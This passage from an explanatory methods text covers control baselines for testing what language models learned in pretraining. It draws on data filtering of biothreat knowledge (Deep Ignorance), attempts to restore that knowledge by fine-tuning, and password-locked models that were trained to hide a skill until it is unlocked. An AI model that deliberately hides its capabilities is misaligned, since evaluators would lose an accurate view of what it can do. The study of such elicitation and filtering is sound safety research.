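A base pretrained on synthetic data, such as Lu and colleagues' transformer trained only to remember random bits, tests whether general operations are enough. A base pretrained on unrelated text, such as the model trained on fiction in the invented chemistry quiz, can also parse the questions. Both bases should have the same architecture as the main model and be trained on as many tokens.

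### Filtering out one topic

The most demanding of these controls is a model pretrained in the same way except that the topic was left out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models to test whether filtering could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of openly released models. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless.

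O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a four-option quiz on biology related to biological threats. A model can guess many of the answers without any knowledge of biology, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a second version that never shows the model the options together and counts the answer it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Chance is 25% on both versions.

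| Pretraining data | Quiz without guessable questions | Options shown separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering lowered the quiz scores by 8 to 12 points but hardly changed general knowledge. The filtered models may have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents that excluded the filtered topics. Both improved by about 2 points and the gap stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format probably didn't cause the gap.

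They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on the topic, over roughly 10,000 steps. They used LoRA in two of the runs and trained all the weights in two others. EleutherAI reports in a blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, that every model improved. But the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one, even though the quiz questions came from the same body of papers, so the fine-tuning could teach the answers as well as bring them out.

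Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text distinguished hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. It did not improve the filtered models' scores on the topic, but it quickly restored the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues had suppressed in the unfiltered model after pretraining.

When a quiz question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so they could still use text about the topic. This makes them far better controls than a random network for claims about knowledge of the topic.

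On labelled test documents, the filter's list of terms caught 98% of those on the topic, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the topic. The strongly filtered model therefore also missed a good deal of harmless biology, which may explain some of its lower score. If a filter instead lets relevant documents through, the comparison underestimates what the ordinary model learned from them.

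A filtered model might also be weaker in general, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares models at points in pretraining where they did equally well on general knowledge. Comparisons of learning speed need particular care. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that the gap in how fast they learned the topic depended on how their weights were scaled.

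### Testing on a known hidden skill

If an adapter fails to bring out a skill, the model may lack the skill or the adapter may be too weak to elicit it. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The experimenter hides a skill in a copy of the pretrained model, trains the adapter on that copy, and measures what share of the gap it closes between the locked score (with the skill hidden) and the unlocked score (with the skill available).

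If the locked model scores 30%, the unlocked one 71% and the adapted one 67%, the adapter has recovered 37 of the 41 points lost to locking, or 90%. A low score from this adapter on another model would then be fairly good evidence that the other model lacks the skill. If the adapter had recovered only 20% of the gap, that low score would be weak evidence.

In the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, the number of training examples needed to unlock a skill depended heavily on the task. The multiple-choice test MMLU took a few hundred examples, while tasks with long answers often took only one. The answer to each MMLU question is a single letter, which is less informative than a long answer and easier to memorize. Training on 20 multiple-choice questions might therefore fail to reveal a skill that the model certainly had.

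The source of the demonstrations also matters. On one task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Fine-tuning on answers from the strong model it was originally trained to imitate restored its unlocked score, but fine-tuning on reference explanations did not, no matter how many were used.

How the experimenter hides the skill also affects the result. Most of the locked models learned the skill first, then learned to hide it in a short second round of training. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small transformers from random weights to have the skill and hide it at the same time, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These transformers needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

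Naturally hidden skills may be even harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do each task well, which probably made the skill easier to bring back. Success on a password-locked model is therefore a minimum requirement for an adapter, but it may overstate the adapter's sensitivity to skills that nobody planted.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter trains the same adapter on five versions of a network and tests each on a four-choice quiz about one topic. The scores in this example are invented.

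| Base | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26% | – |
| Random | 27% | 1 point |
| Unrelated pretraining | 48% | 21 points |
| Topic filtered out | 52% | 4 points |
| Ordinary pretraining | 71% | 19 points |

The zero base scores about the same as guessing, so the adapter did not learn the task on its own. The random base does not score meaningfully better, which means random features did not help this adapter.

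Unrelated pretraining adds 21 points. This base model has never read about the topic, so it may have learned from the training questions, as the fiction reader did. The gain might also come from clues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, close to the 48% here. The experimenter should test the adapted model on the options without the questions before concluding that the model learned any facts.

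The 4-point gain from the broader, filtered pretraining may be chance. With 1,000 questions, and treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The gain is less than twice that. With 4,000 questions the standard error would fall to 1.1 points, and a 4-point gain would be hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty in both cases.

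The last step adds 19 points and is the best evidence that the ordinary model learned about the topic in pretraining. Someone who compared the ordinary model only with the random base would report an advantage of 44 points, though 25 of those points appeared without any text on the topic.

Guessing also makes the difference between the models look smaller. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the ordinary model knows about 61% of the answers and the filtered one 36%, a difference of 25 points, compared with 19 in the raw scores.

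Some of this difference could still come from faster learning on the training questions. Testing on facts independent of those questions would rule this out. Repeating the comparison with different adapter sizes would show whether the differences between the base models stay about the same or are specific to this adapter.

### What the controls cost

Zero, random and shuffled bases need no pretraining, only adapter training. A filtered base needs a whole pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that each of theirs took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. The contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

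One of their long fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. A sweep over five adapter sizes, seven learning rates and two bases takes 70 runs with one seed. Adding four more seeds at the best learning rate for each size and base brings the total to 110 runs. If each run took 34 GPU-hours, the comparison would take 3,740 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the compute needed to train one filtered base. Most adapters train much faster, so the actual total would be lower.

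Anyone studying the same area of biology can use the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released instead of pretraining their own. For another topic, pretraining a filtered model with a billion parameters on the same amount of text would take about a seventh as much compute as theirs, though its results might not hold for larger models.

It makes sense to start with the controls that need the least compute. If the randomly initialized base matches the pretrained one at every adapter size, there is no reason to train a filtered base.
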